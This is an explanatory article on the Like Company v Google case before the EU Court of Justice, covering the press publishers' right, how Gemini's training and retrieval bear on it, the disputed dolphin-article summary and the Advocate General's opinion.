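# Like Company v Google: the Hungarian lawsuit over Gemini and the questions referred to the EU Court of Justice

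## The press publishers' right and how Gemini answers questions about the news

*Like Company v Google* (Case C-250/25) is a Hungarian lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard. Like Company, which runs free news sites, accuses Google Ireland of using its articles without permission. The Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how EU law applies to such a chatbot. This is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, but the judges have yet to rule. Understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of the right that EU law gave news publishers in 2019 and of how a chatbot obtains news.

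### Article 15 of the CDSM Directive

The right comes from Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the directive on copyright in the digital single market (CDSM Directive). Member states implement directives through their own laws, so a Hungarian publisher sues under Hungarian copyright law, which the courts interpret in the light of Article 15. That article lets press publishers authorise or prohibit two online uses of their publications by an "information society service provider": copying them and making them available to the public. An information society service is one normally offered for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. Search engines, social networks and news aggregators all qualify, and the payment may come from advertisers.

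Only a publisher established in a member state holds the right, and its registered office, central administration or principal place of business must be in the Union. News agencies count as publishers too. The right covers press publications, which are collections made up mainly of journalistic writing, though they may include photographs and videos. A press publication must form part of a periodical or regularly updated title, inform the general public, and appear under the editorial responsibility and control of a service provider. Daily newspapers, magazines and news websites meet the definition, but scientific journals and blogs that no publisher controls do not. Although the definition fits a newspaper issue better than a single story, use of a press publication can consist of using one article or part of one, according to recital 58 of the directive. Recitals are the numbered explanations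 that precede a directive's articles and guide their interpretation.

The press publishers' right expires two years after publication, counted from 1 January of the following year. A report from July 2023, such as the one at issue in Hungary, was therefore protected until the end of 2025. Expiry does not undo a claim over use during the term. Anything first published before 6 June 2019 was never protected by the right. An author's copyright, by comparison, lasts until seventy years after the author's death.

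Several uses do not require the publisher's permission. Anyone may link to an article, and individuals may use press publications privately or non-commercially, for instance by sharing a story with friends. This exemption covers the individual user, not the company whose service carries the story. Online services may also use "individual words or very short extracts". Article 15 sets no word limit for these extracts, and the EU legislature added only that courts should not interpret the exclusion so broadly that the right loses its effect. The ordinary copyright exceptions also apply, including quotation for criticism or review.

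The right also does not cover facts, which may be the most important limit for a chatbot, though this is stated in recital 57 and not in the article itself. A chatbot provider may therefore report that a singer wants to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, whoever broke the news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion in the Like Company case, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar considers that the right protects only the form of expression, meaning the particular way a publication tells its story. In his view, the right exists to protect the investment behind a publication, and a monopoly on the news itself would go well beyond that.

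### Why publishers got a right of their own

Before 2019, EU law did not recognise press publishers as rightholders in their publications. A publisher generally had to rely on rights acquired from the journalists and photographers to license articles to an aggregator or to sue one. The EU legislature described such licensing and enforcement as "often complex and inefficient". Aggregators and media monitoring services had also built businesses on reusing news, while publishers' revenues had fallen sharply. The legislature responded by giving publishers a right in their own name, as record producers and broadcasters already had for their recordings and broadcasts. Lawyers call such rights "related" or "neighbouring" rights because they exist alongside copyright.

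The press publishers' right rewards a publisher for organising and paying for a publication, whereas copyright rewards an author for creating a text. Both can apply to the same article. The publisher cannot invoke its right against the author, or against someone else to whom a freelancer has licensed the same piece, and authors must receive an appropriate share of what online services pay. Like Company relies only on the publishers' right. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles.

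The strength of the new right remained uncertain for some years. Szpunar took a rather economic view of it in a case that Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought against Italian rules on payments to publishers. He found that the right lacks the general nature of copyright, according to *Advocate General Szpunar* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion. He saw its aim more as setting terms for use and securing publishers a fair share of the revenue than as letting them block online services, which might hurt the publishers more than the services.

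The Court decided that case on 12 May 2026. Di Giorgi (2026), in *Meta v. AGCOM*, describes the judgment as its first interpretation of Article 15. The Court accepted that a member state may entitle publishers to fair remuneration and oblige online services to negotiate, but it set conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications*, 2026): the payment must be the price of an authorisation, the publisher must remain free to refuse authorisation or grant it for nothing, and a service that does not use the publications owes nothing. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*, points to paragraph 62, where the Court called the rights "preventive" and barred member states from replacing them with a mere claim to money. She infers that proposals to let AI developers train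 on protected works without consent, in return for a payment, have no legal foundation. That inference seems sound for schemes that replace the power to refuse with a payment, but it does not apply where the law contains an exception, because the developer then needs no consent.

Since the Meta judgment, much depends on what counts as "use". Szpunar addressed this question again on 19 November 2026, in an opinion on a Belgian law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that Article 15 does not apply where publishers themselves post their material on an online service, but does apply where the provider reuses a publication that is already online. Chatbots that draw on news sites are far closer to the second situation, although the judges have not yet adopted the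 distinction.

### Reproduction, making available, and text and data mining

The CDSM Directive takes the content of the publishers' two rights from an older law, Directive 2001/29/EC (the InfoSoc Directive). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out both provisions. Under Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, reproduction means making a copy by any means and in any form, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, whole or partial. By that definition, a server that holds a web page in memory for a second has in principle reproduced it. The directive exempts certain temporary copies, however. They must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve only to enable a transmission or a lawful use, and have no independent economic significance.

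Under Article 3(2), making available to the public means giving members of the public access to protected material at a place and time they choose. For example, putting an article on an open website makes it available, even if nobody opens the page. A company that copies a million articles onto a private server reproduces them without making them available to the public, so only the reproduction right covers that copying.

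Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Because a computer normally has to copy a text to analyse it, mining would often infringe the reproduction right. Article 4 of the CDSM Directive therefore contains the TDM exception, which permits such copying if the miner has lawful access to the material and the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use. For material on the open web, the European Union legislature considered a reservation appropriate only in machine-readable form, and gave metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Article 4 expressly limits the press publishers' right under Article 15, so a publisher who makes no reservation cannot use that right to stop the mining.

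The Article 4 exception covers copying and extraction, but not showing the material to the public afterwards. Article 3 contains a separate exception for universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice, among other questions, whether training a commercial chatbot's model falls under Article 4.

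### Training and retrieval

An article can influence a chatbot's answer by two quite different routes, and the legal definitions bear on them differently.

Gemini runs on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that generate text. Each network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write a sentence, it computes how probable each possible next token is. The system then picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

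Developers train the network by feeding it large amounts of text, comparing its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A single article contributes many tiny adjustments, mixed with those from every other text. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, describe the result as an encoding of statistical patterns and not a fixation of protected expression. That description is fair for most texts, but less so where a model has memorised a passage and can output it nearly word for word, which happens most readily with texts that recur often in the training data. Training takes place before any user asks anything, so a model whose training ended in the spring contains nothing about a storm that summer.

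Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google also calls grounding, fills that gap. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes it as collecting information from the web in real time to make answers more accurate and reliable.

Suppose a user asks Gemini one afternoon why the ferries on Lake Balaton stopped running that morning. Gemini first has to determine that the question requires current information, and it turns the user's words into one or more search queries. Google Search looks these up in an index that Google has built in advance by visiting websites and recording their contents. It then returns a ranked set of pages, perhaps two local news reports and a notice from the ferry company.

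Next the system obtains the text of those pages. Retrieval systems in general may fetch the text from the site at that moment or use a copy stored earlier. The software inserts the relevant passages, or sometimes whole pages, into the model's input next to the user's question, with instructions to base the answer on them. The user normally sees none of this. The model processes the inserted article as more text to continue from, just as it would if the user had pasted it into the chat.

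The model then generates its answer token by token. The words of the retrieved articles and the patterns learned in training both strongly influence the probability of each token. The answer may therefore state the facts in new words or follow an article's phrasing closely. It may also contain statements that appear in none of the sources, which engineers call hallucinations. The service often adds links to the pages it drew on.

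None of this changes the model's weights. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars that commented on the case, also notes that the data used in retrieval is not generally part of the model's learning process. A company could keep the retrieved pages and train a later model on them, but that would be a separate act requiring its own legal assessment.

The Hungarian court's description of Gemini conflates the model with the service that retrieves articles for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes Gemini as a model that is neither a database nor an information retrieval system and stores no copies of the data it collects, yet the same paragraph says it draws on the database of Google Search. The first statement is roughly right about the model, which holds no library of articles, and the second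 is roughly right about the service built around it, which uses one. The confusion matters legally because Szpunar treats retrieval as an "online use" of a press publication within Article 15 and training as outside it.

### robots.txt and Google-Extended

Publishers have some technical means of influencing both routes. Search engines and AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that automatically visit sites and copy their content. A site's owner can use robots.txt, a short text file at the top level of the site, to list which parts specific crawlers, or all crawlers, may or may not visit. Google says the file can cover individual pages or the whole site. The file works only if the crawler's operator respects it, whereas a paywall or login withholds the text from anyone without access.

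Google-Extended is a name that a site owner can enter in that file to set rules for Google's AI products. Google's documentation explains that there is no separate crawler with that name. Google's existing crawlers visit the pages, and the entry only controls how their content is used. The documentation's sample rule closes a folder called "archive" to Google-Extended but leaves one item inside it open. Search Engine Journal reports that Google later clarified that the setting covers both training and grounding for Gemini models and does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search. It therefore cannot keep a site out of AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google places among its search results.

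A publisher can also block Google's crawler altogether, but this carries a greater risk. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, cites Szpunar's observation that the same Google bots index pages for search and scrape them for the chatbot, so blocking them may affect how the site appears in search results. How much either setting protects a publisher in practice is disputed.

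### The Hungarian court, the Advocate General and the judges

The Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, a Hungarian regional court, will decide Like Company's claim, which concerns one local news site. It suspended its proceedings and made a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This procedure lets a national court ask what a provision of EU law means, or whether an EU act is valid, when a case before it depends on the answer. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the Hungarian court then applies that interpretation to the facts, including what Google fetched and what Gemini answered, and decides who wins. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the Court of Justice notes in its press releases, so the case matters to publishers and AI companies across the EU.

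An Advocate General is a member of the Court who does not judge the case but proposes a legal solution to the judges, in complete independence, before they deliberate. The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice, according to an AFP report on another Google case, *Google suffers setback as EU legal opinion backs record fine* (Cape Times, 2025). In the Meta case, Rosati reads the judgment as substantially endorsing what Szpunar had proposed. In *Like Company*, the judges began deliberating only when Szpunar delivered his opinion, and they may still depart from his result or his reasons.

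## The dolphin article, Gemini's answer and the claim in Hungary

### Like Company and Google Ireland

Like Company Kft. is a Hungarian limited company that runs several web portals. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton, the country's largest lake. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the Hungarian reference, the company sells advertising on its portals, and its income depends on how many people visit each one. The company therefore earns nothing from a reader who gets the story from a chatbot without opening the page.

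The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz writes in TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* that Like Company runs search-optimisation and public-relations sites as well as news portals. He recommends visiting the Balaton site with an ad blocker because the advertising makes it hard to read. Guadamuz has little sympathy for the lawsuit and later co-wrote a study that received Google funding, so his description is not neutral.

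The defendant, Google Ireland Limited, is an Irish subsidiary in the Alphabet group that provides Google Search and Gemini to users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That is presumably why Like Company sued it and not its American parent.

### The article of 21 July 2023

On 21 July 2023 balatonkornyeke.hu reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. He said he had dreamed of this for more than twenty years, according to Rijo's account of the Advocate General's opinion. The article also referred readers to other Like Company stories about Kozsó, covering his interests, a stay in hospital, a prison sentence in the United States and a fine for stealing electricity.

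The Court's summary omits the article's date and headline. Paul Keller, a copyright policy specialist, identified the probable article from the description. His piece for Wolters Kluwer, *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, links to the article and gives its date, which matches the one in the opinion. According to the headline, Kozsó was not giving up and still wanted his dolphins.

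The piece is 579 words long without its repeated links. Balázs Bodó, a professor who also tracked it down, thought it summarised other websites, newspaper stories and television interviews. TechnoLlama reports that Guadamuz came to the same view after browsing the site in machine translation. He found no author names and no page that looked original to him, and the dolphin article's photograph came from Kozsó's Facebook page. He was surprised that Google had not challenged the claim on this ground.

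Such an attack might not have achieved much, because the definition of a press publication requires journalistic writing under a publisher's editorial control, but not first-hand reporting. The origin of the text could still matter in a narrower way. If the article took sentences from other outlets, a chatbot that repeated them would be using those outlets' wording more than Like Company's.

### The prompt and the answer

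A user later asked Gemini for a summary in Hungarian of the "online press publication" on balatonkornyeke.hu about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. The prompt named the website and the subject but did not include the article's text.

Rijo reports that the opinion treats the user as unknown. Guadamuz writes that Like Company typed the prompt itself to start a lawsuit, but the Court's summary of the reference does not confirm this. The prompt's wording gives his claim some support, because "press publication" is the term used in Article 15 and few people looking for news about a singer would choose it. The phrase could also come from a lawyer's paraphrase or a translator. If the publisher did write the prompt, the answer shows what Gemini could produce on request, but not how often ordinary readers used it instead of the publisher's site. Guadamuz doubts that many people would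 type such a question.

It is also unclear which version of the chatbot replied, because the date of the reply is missing and Google changed both the chatbot's name and its underlying models during the period of the claim.

The Hungarian court described the reply only as a detailed response that included a summary of information from Like Company's news media. The opinion contains more of its content, and Rijo's account of it allows a comparison with the article:

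| Point | The dolphin article | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Kozsó wants dolphins at Lake Balaton | The same plan |
| Where the dolphins would live | An aquarium at the lake | A special pool on the Tihany peninsula |
| Size | No figures | 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water |
| Objections | None | Some critics fear that the dolphins would not adapt and that construction would harm the environment |

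The article did not mention the peninsula, the measurements or the critics. The measurements are also inconsistent, since a pool of that length, width and depth would hold 1,875 cubic metres, not 1,000. A reader could have noticed this inconsistency without seeing the article, but would have had no similar clue that the critics were not in it.

Szpunar counts the pool among the statements that "find[] no basis" in the publication. This seems slightly strict, since the article mentioned an aquarium, which is not very different from a pool for dolphins. The pool is the only added detail that resembles anything in the article, and the singer, the dolphins and the lake were already in the prompt. The details that Rijo reports are therefore weak evidence that Gemini had the article's text as input when it generated the answer, although Google accepts that the reply referred to some of the facts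 in Like Company's articles.

When the reference became public in 2025, Guadamuz gave the same prompt to several chatbots. Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek did not produce a summary, though Perplexity offered some general information about dolphins in Lake Balaton. ChatGPT replied with 215 words and Gemini with 235, about two-fifths of the article's length. He saw no sign of direct copying in either. His test is weak evidence about the original answer, because he used later versions of the software and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. It does show that Gemini would still summarise the article for someone who supplied only the site's name and the topic.

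### What Like Company claims

Like Company asked the Hungarian court to find that Google had infringed its press publishers' right by reproducing its publications and making them available to the public. CMS's *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2025), an entry in the law firm's tracker of AI lawsuits, lists only one remedy, a finding of infringement. Such a finding would not bring the publisher any money by itself, but it could help in a later claim for compensation or in negotiations over a licence.

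Some early commentary, including Guadamuz's, described the lawsuit as a copyright claim as well. Like Company settled that point at the hearing by stating that it claims no copyright in the articles. The choice makes practical sense for a site that publishes unsigned articles, because to rely on copyright, the company would have to show that each text was original and that it had acquired the author's rights.

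Like Company alleges that Google used its publications continually and in different ways over many months, and that it also trained the models behind Gemini on them. The Hungarian court added that different answers may display different parts of a publication, so a user could assemble a fuller version from several answers. According to Rijo, however, the dolphin answer is the only example the publisher produced. The date of that answer is unknown.

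Like Company argues that the answer shows the chatbot "knew" the content of the publication, and that the use exceeded the very short extracts that Article 15 exempts. It says Google may use only an article's title without permission. It also objects to measuring a "very short extract" as a proportion of the article, because a small share of a long text can still be a substantial passage. It accepts that it allowed search engines to display its content, but denies that this permission covered fuller use by a chatbot. It adds that consent cannot be inferred, because Google paid nothing.

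The publisher says the summary was so thorough that the user no longer needed to visit the portal, and that it lost traffic and advertising income as a result, according to a report by the Polish news agency PAP in Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026). *First AI copyright case reaches the CJEU*, by the law firm Peterka & Partners, likewise presents the case as a defence of an advertising-based business model.

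This complaint still has some force despite the inaccuracies in the answer. A summary with an imaginary pool is a poor substitute for the article, but a user who trusts it has no reason to open the page. On the other hand, whoever wrote the prompt already knew that the article existed and where to find it. If that person worked for Like Company, the site lost no genuine visitor because of this answer. According to the Court's summary, Gemini also highlights a web page when it quotes a longer passage from it, so that the user can open the page with one click.

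The European Copyright Society considers the publisher's complaint plausible but calls the reference "factually murky". This is partly because Like Company asked the Hungarian court to consult the EU judges while the parties were still defining the subject matter of their dispute, so that both sides could frame their arguments around the answers. Much of what the EU court knows about the exchange therefore comes from the parties' assertions.

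### The period of the claim

The official documents give the same start date for the alleged infringement, 13 June 2023, but different end dates. The Court's summary of the reference gives 7 February 2024, which CMS repeats. The opinion and the press release that accompanied it, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), give 31 May 2024. Neither the summary nor the press release explains the difference.

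The chatbot's change of name may explain the different end dates. Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024, the day after the shorter period ends. Like Company may have pleaded one period for Bard and another for Gemini, or it may have begun with a claim about Bard and extended it. The later date appears in the more recent documents and is probably the better guide to the current claim.

The start date is odd too, because it falls more than five weeks before the dolphin article appeared. Keller noticed this and thought one of the dates was probably wrong. Both could be right if the claim also concerns other articles, as Like Company's description of continual use suggests. However, Google opened Bard to users in the EU only on 13 July 2023, exactly one month after the alleged infringement began, so someone may have written June for July. An earlier start would make sense for the allegation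 about training, since a company can train a model before it offers the chatbot in Hungary.

### Google's defence

Google asked the Hungarian court to dismiss the claim. On the facts, it argues that the answer was not identical to Like Company's articles and only referred to some of the facts in them. The answer also contained information that did not come from those articles. Google says this information made up most of the answer and attributes it to "hallucination". It describes generative AI as an experimental technology that can misinterpret things or make them up.

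This explanation is awkward for a company to give about its own product, but it helps Google in a dispute over a right that does not protect facts. Gemini cannot have copied the wording of a passage about a pool's dimensions from an article that had no such passage. The explanation also fits the answer's inconsistent figures, but it does not cover the part of the answer that was not invented. The Hungarian court says the lawsuit concerns text "partially identical" to a publisher's web page, whereas Google says the overlap consists of facts. Comparing the two Hungarian texts sentence by sentence would show which description is right, and Guadamuz's later experiment cannot replace that comparison.

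Google also describes Gemini as a creative tool that people use to find ideas, look for simple explanations and work more productively. That description is in some tension with the Court's press release, which says that retrieval makes chatbots of this type suitable for finding out about current events.

According to Google, a user who pastes an article into the prompt can get an altered version of it back, but the prompt recorded in the court papers contains no pasted article. Google also stated that Gemini collects data through Google Search. In his Wolters Kluwer post, Keller takes this as support for the view that the chatbot searched for the article and summarised what it found. He considers this almost certain, because the article was too recent to have been in the model's training data. His argument assumes that the exchange took place soon after publication, which is less secure now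 that the claim runs to the end of May 2024. Szpunar also works on the basis that Gemini "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer queries. The amount of invented detail in the answer gives some reason for caution, since a model with the article in its input would have been less likely to make up details, although models do sometimes add false statements to a text they have been given.

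Google's legal arguments do not depend on the hallucinations. It says that it trained the chatbot outside Hungary and without Hungarian hardware, so Hungarian law does not apply to the training. It also says that the answers reached no "new public", the Court's term for an audience the original publication did not address, because anyone on the internet could already read the articles. It considers any extracts short enough to use freely. If the Hungarian court finds that Google did copy the articles or make them available, Google relies on the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining. It also invokes users' freedom of expression and information, and argues that a service provider has no general duty to check the web pages its search results lead to.

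## The four questions and the proceedings in Luxembourg

The Budapest Környéki Törvényszék decided on 10 March 2025 to consult the Court of Justice, which received the request on 3 April. According to the Court's summary of the request, the Hungarian judges did so because they had never ruled on such a dispute and were unsure whether the directives covered chatbots that appeared after the EU had adopted those laws. They also regarded the Hungarian provisions as essentially identical to the EU ones, so the Court's answer would largely settle what Hungarian law means.

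### What the Hungarian court asked

In Question 1, the Hungarian court asks whether displaying a chatbot's answer to a user is a communication to the public and, if so, whether it matters that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns it has observed. The court assumes that the answer contains text "partially identical" to a press publisher's web pages, and that this text is long enough for Article 15 to protect it.

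The assumption about length skips a dispute between Like Company and Google over what counts as a "very short extract", and the EU judges could answer question 1 without settling it. The question's terminology is also slightly off. It refers to communication to the public, a broader right that EU law gives to authors and that includes broadcasting, for example. Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive, which the Hungarian court cites, covers only making available to the public, so Szpunar treats the question as one about making available. Article 3(2) does not mention how software composes a text, so its wording gives Google little support for treating next-word prediction as a defence in itself.

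Question 2 is whether a company that trains a chatbot's language model on press publications reproduces them in the legal sense, given that the model learns to recognise linguistic patterns.

In question 3, which arises only if the answer to question 2 is yes, the Hungarian court asks whether the TDM exception permits copying "lawfully accessible works". The exception does not apply when a publisher has reserved its rights, but the Hungarian court does not ask about that case. If the Court of Justice simply answered yes, the Hungarian court would know that the exception can cover training, but not whether it covered any training on Like Company's articles.

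Question 4 is whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press publication when a user gives an instruction that matches the publication's text or refers to it, and the reply displays some or all of the publication's content. The two kinds of instruction should be considered separately. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a shorter version, the provider can plausibly argue that the user is responsible for the copy, having supplied the text. The dolphin prompt only named a website and a topic, so whatever Gemini took from the article must have reached it some other way.

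The questions map onto the two directives as follows:

| Question | Act | InfoSoc Directive | CDSM Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displaying an answer that partly matches an article | Article 3(2), making available to the public | Article 15(1), press publishers' right |
| 2 | Training the model | Article 2, reproduction | Article 15(1), press publishers' right |
| 3 | Training the model, if it involves reproduction | None cited | Article 4, TDM exception |
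| 4 | Generating an answer from a prompt that matches or refers to an article | Article 2, reproduction | Article 15(1), press publishers' right |

In answering questions 1 and 4, Szpunar examines the copies that Google's systems may make while fetching an article from the web, although none of the four questions expressly concerns them. He also discusses whether publishers implicitly consent to such use and whether EU law can apply to it territorially, which the parties had argued but the Hungarian court had not asked about. The Court of Justice often reformulates questions in this way to give the national court an answer it can use.

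### What critics found wrong with the reference

Paul Keller was among the first to object, in a Wolters Kluwer post in May 2025. He found question 1 interesting and called question 3 the "billion-euro question" for AI training in Europe, but he thought its connection with this lawsuit was "spurious at best". He thought that the chatbot had probably summarised the live page, and that the exchange therefore did not depend on Google having trained the model on the dolphin article.

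Keller compares the process with Google Translate. When a user gives Translate a web address, Google also feeds the page's text into an AI model, which returns it in another form. Keller sees the main difference in presentation, since Translate keeps the look of the original site while Gemini puts its summary in a chat window. The comparison shows that the technique was not new, but it is less helpful on the legal question, because a translation mostly serves people who could not have read the original, whereas a Hungarian summary can replace a Hungarian article for the same readers.

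He worried that judges who misunderstood the technology might restrict what individuals can do with publicly available content. He also wanted the Court to wait for a case that actually involves training before deciding whether the TDM exception covers it. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* supports treating training and output separately. A company may train a model in a country whose law permits the copying, even if the same act would infringe copyright elsewhere. The chatbot may later compose an answer from the live web without using any copy made for training. A ruling on either the training or the answer therefore need not decide the other.

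The reference makes this separation difficult because its account of the technology is confused. It lists Google Search among the company's generative AI chatbots and describes Gemini as working similarly to a search engine. It also explains the chatbot's training as the observation and matching of patterns, "something known as 'string searching'". String searching means looking for an exact sequence of characters in a text, as a word processor's "find" command does. Training a language model is quite different. Question 2 repeats the phrase about observing and matching patterns, so if the judges took it literally, they would be ruling on a process that does not produce a language model.

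The factual record is also thin. It is based on one prompt and one answer, and the Court's summary contains no finding on how Gemini obtained its information about the article. The summary also does not identify which passages of the answer matched Like Company's text, although question 1 presupposes that some did.

In its comment, the European Copyright Society adds the legal objection that the reference strays from its actual subject, the press publishers' right, towards authors' works. Several details in the request support this. Question 3 refers to "works", the usual term for what copyright protects, and Like Company complained that the chatbot had used works by Hungarian authors. The Hungarian court even wondered whether Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive might prevent Article 15 from applying, which is odd because Article 15 gives publishers the very right that Article 3(2) defines.

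Copyright protects a passage only if it is original, whereas the press publishers' right in Article 15 has no such condition but excludes very short extracts. A chatbot's answer might therefore infringe one right and not the other. Confusion between the two rights has persisted. On the day of the opinion, Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) said that Gemini might break "copyright rules", although Like Company claims no copyright in the articles.

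The European Copyright Society published a comment on the case on 4 March 2026, six days before the hearing. Péter Mezei, Martin Kretschmer and three other scholars wrote it. The Society states that no stakeholder funds or instructs it and that its opinions represent a majority of its members. It advised that, if the Court found the reference admissible, it should answer questions 1 and 4 together. Szpunar's opinion also groups them.

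The Society also warns in its comment that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, offer AI as a service. It argues that this would not ensure that creators had consented or received a fair share of the revenue. The Society presumably reasons that only very large companies could afford licences from enough rightholders, and that publishers might keep most of the money.

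This danger seems greater for training than for retrieval. A developer needs a huge number of texts to train a competitive model, so a duty to license each of them could shut out smaller firms. A service that fetches news can start with a few publishers and leave out those that refuse. Szpunar's approach would avoid much of the problem, because he considers training generally lawful under the TDM exception. He also warns against expecting too much from this field of law, which he thinks can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications.

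### Why the Advocate General finds the reference admissible

The Hungarian request falls short of the standard Szpunar recommends. In *Vade mecum*, a short guide to preliminary references, Szpunar (2025) advises national courts to set out the facts and law clearly, explain why EU law is relevant and ask precise questions. He devotes a separate part of his opinion in *Like Company* to the "vagueness" of the request, but still finds it "admissible overall".

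Under settled case-law, the Court of Justice presumes that a national court's questions are relevant to the dispute before it, so even a flawed reference can be admissible. The Court refuses to answer only where the questions plainly have nothing to do with the dispute, the problem is hypothetical, or the Court lacks the factual or legal material it needs to give a useful answer.

The CJEU does reject references on the last of these grounds. Its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 8 December 2025* (2025), in a dispute with Spain's social security authorities, held a reference manifestly inadmissible because it lacked detail about the national legislation and its link to the EU provisions at issue. The Hungarian court gave more of this detail, citing particular paragraphs of the Hungarian copyright act and explaining that they were essentially the same as the EU rules. It also supplied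 the prompt, a brief description of the reply and both parties' arguments. This is enough to show what Like Company and Google disagree about, though it leaves important facts open.

Under admissibility, Szpunar also considers whether Like Company is a press publisher. Only a press publisher can rely on Article 15, so if Like Company were plainly not one, the EU judges' answers could not help the Hungarian court decide the lawsuit, and all four questions would be hypothetical.

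The request contains some support for Like Company's status as a press publisher. The Hungarian court describes it as a news media publisher that, during the period of the claim, mainly published literary works of a journalistic nature, which closely follows the directive's definition of a press publication. The company is also Hungarian, which helps it meet the requirement of being established in a member state. In a preliminary reference, the Court of Justice normally accepts the facts as the national court presents them, so it would have been unusual for Szpunar to reject the request because of outside doubts about how much original reporting the Balaton site contains.

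Admissibility does not settle whether Like Company's portals are press publications. The Court of Justice's press release on the opinion describes the company more cautiously than the reference does, as an operator of web portals that seeks protection for its articles under the press publishers' right. In principle, the Hungarian court could still examine each portal against the definition of a press publication and conclude that some do not meet it.

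The word "overall" also leaves room for exceptions. Szpunar advises the Court to reject questions 2 and 3 as hypothetical, because he sees no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and does not regard training as an online use. He answers them anyway to help the judges, but says that some of these views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. His approach resembles what Keller and the Society wanted, since it directs the judges to the chatbot's answers and away from training, but it still gives them a full discussion of training if they choose to rule on it.

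### The hearing of 10 March 2026

The Court heard the case as a Grand Chamber of fifteen judges, which it uses mainly for difficult or important cases. President Koen Lenaerts presided, and Octavia Spineanu-Matei was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case for the others and drafts the judgment. Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews* reports the main exchanges.

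Gyula Rátz, Like Company's lawyer, described the dolphin answer as just one example of a wider problem. He told the judges that the lawsuit concerned Google's continuous use of the company's publications without consent or compensation. He said, "Today, we are deciding the future of quality journalism," and asked whether publishers' rights still have any practical force when AI tools answer readers directly instead of sending them to the source.

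That was an ambitious claim for a lawsuit with so little documented use. Google's lawyer, Albrecht Conrad, told the Court that the Hungarian proceedings contained no evidence that Gemini had reproduced a specific article. Rátz's wider argument may affect how the judges interpret Article 15, but it does not make up for the missing evidence in Hungary.

Google objected that Hungarian law did not apply to the training of its model. Like Company replied that where a company trains its model should not matter under EU law, since technology companies could otherwise escape European rules by moving their servers abroad.

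Google mainly argued that chatbots generate new text rather than retrieve stored articles. Zoltán Szür, another of its lawyers, pointed to the model's next-word prediction. Conrad added that this process may by its nature produce text that already exists elsewhere. On this view, there is always some statistical chance that an answer will resemble an article, and the resemblance does not show that the model copied anything.

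This describes a language model working alone. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that looks things up, because a close resemblance to an article in the model's input is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Google had told the Hungarian court that Gemini uses Google Search to collect data, so its explanation at the hearing was more relevant to the training questions than to an answer about a named web page.

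Spineanu-Matei asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged a risk of "textual memorization", whatever the chatbot's intended purpose. Conrad conceded that with a statistical system, the reproduction of existing text could not be completely ruled out, but repeated that there was no evidence of it in this case. The judge's question exposed a gap in Google's account, because repeating a memorised passage is different from arriving at the same words by chance. The concession makes it harder to argue that next-word prediction can never result in a copy.

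The European Commission, which may submit its views in any preliminary reference, urged the judges to distinguish between training a model and the model's later output. It argued that detecting patterns across large datasets does not in itself reproduce protected works, although the legal assessment depends on how the system works in practice.

Szpunar later concluded instead that training does involve reproduction, which the TDM exception generally permits. Either view would usually leave a developer free to train, but they differ when a publisher has opted out by reserving its rights. If training involved no reproduction, the reservation would have no copying to prevent, whereas under Szpunar's analysis it can have an effect.

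Courthouse News reports no arguments from member states, so its account does not show whether any governments supported the publisher, Google or the Commission's middle position.

Courthouse News mentions in its headline AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, but all the exchanges it reports concern the Gemini chatbot. The article does not mention AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature. The four questions also refer only to a chatbot based on a language model.

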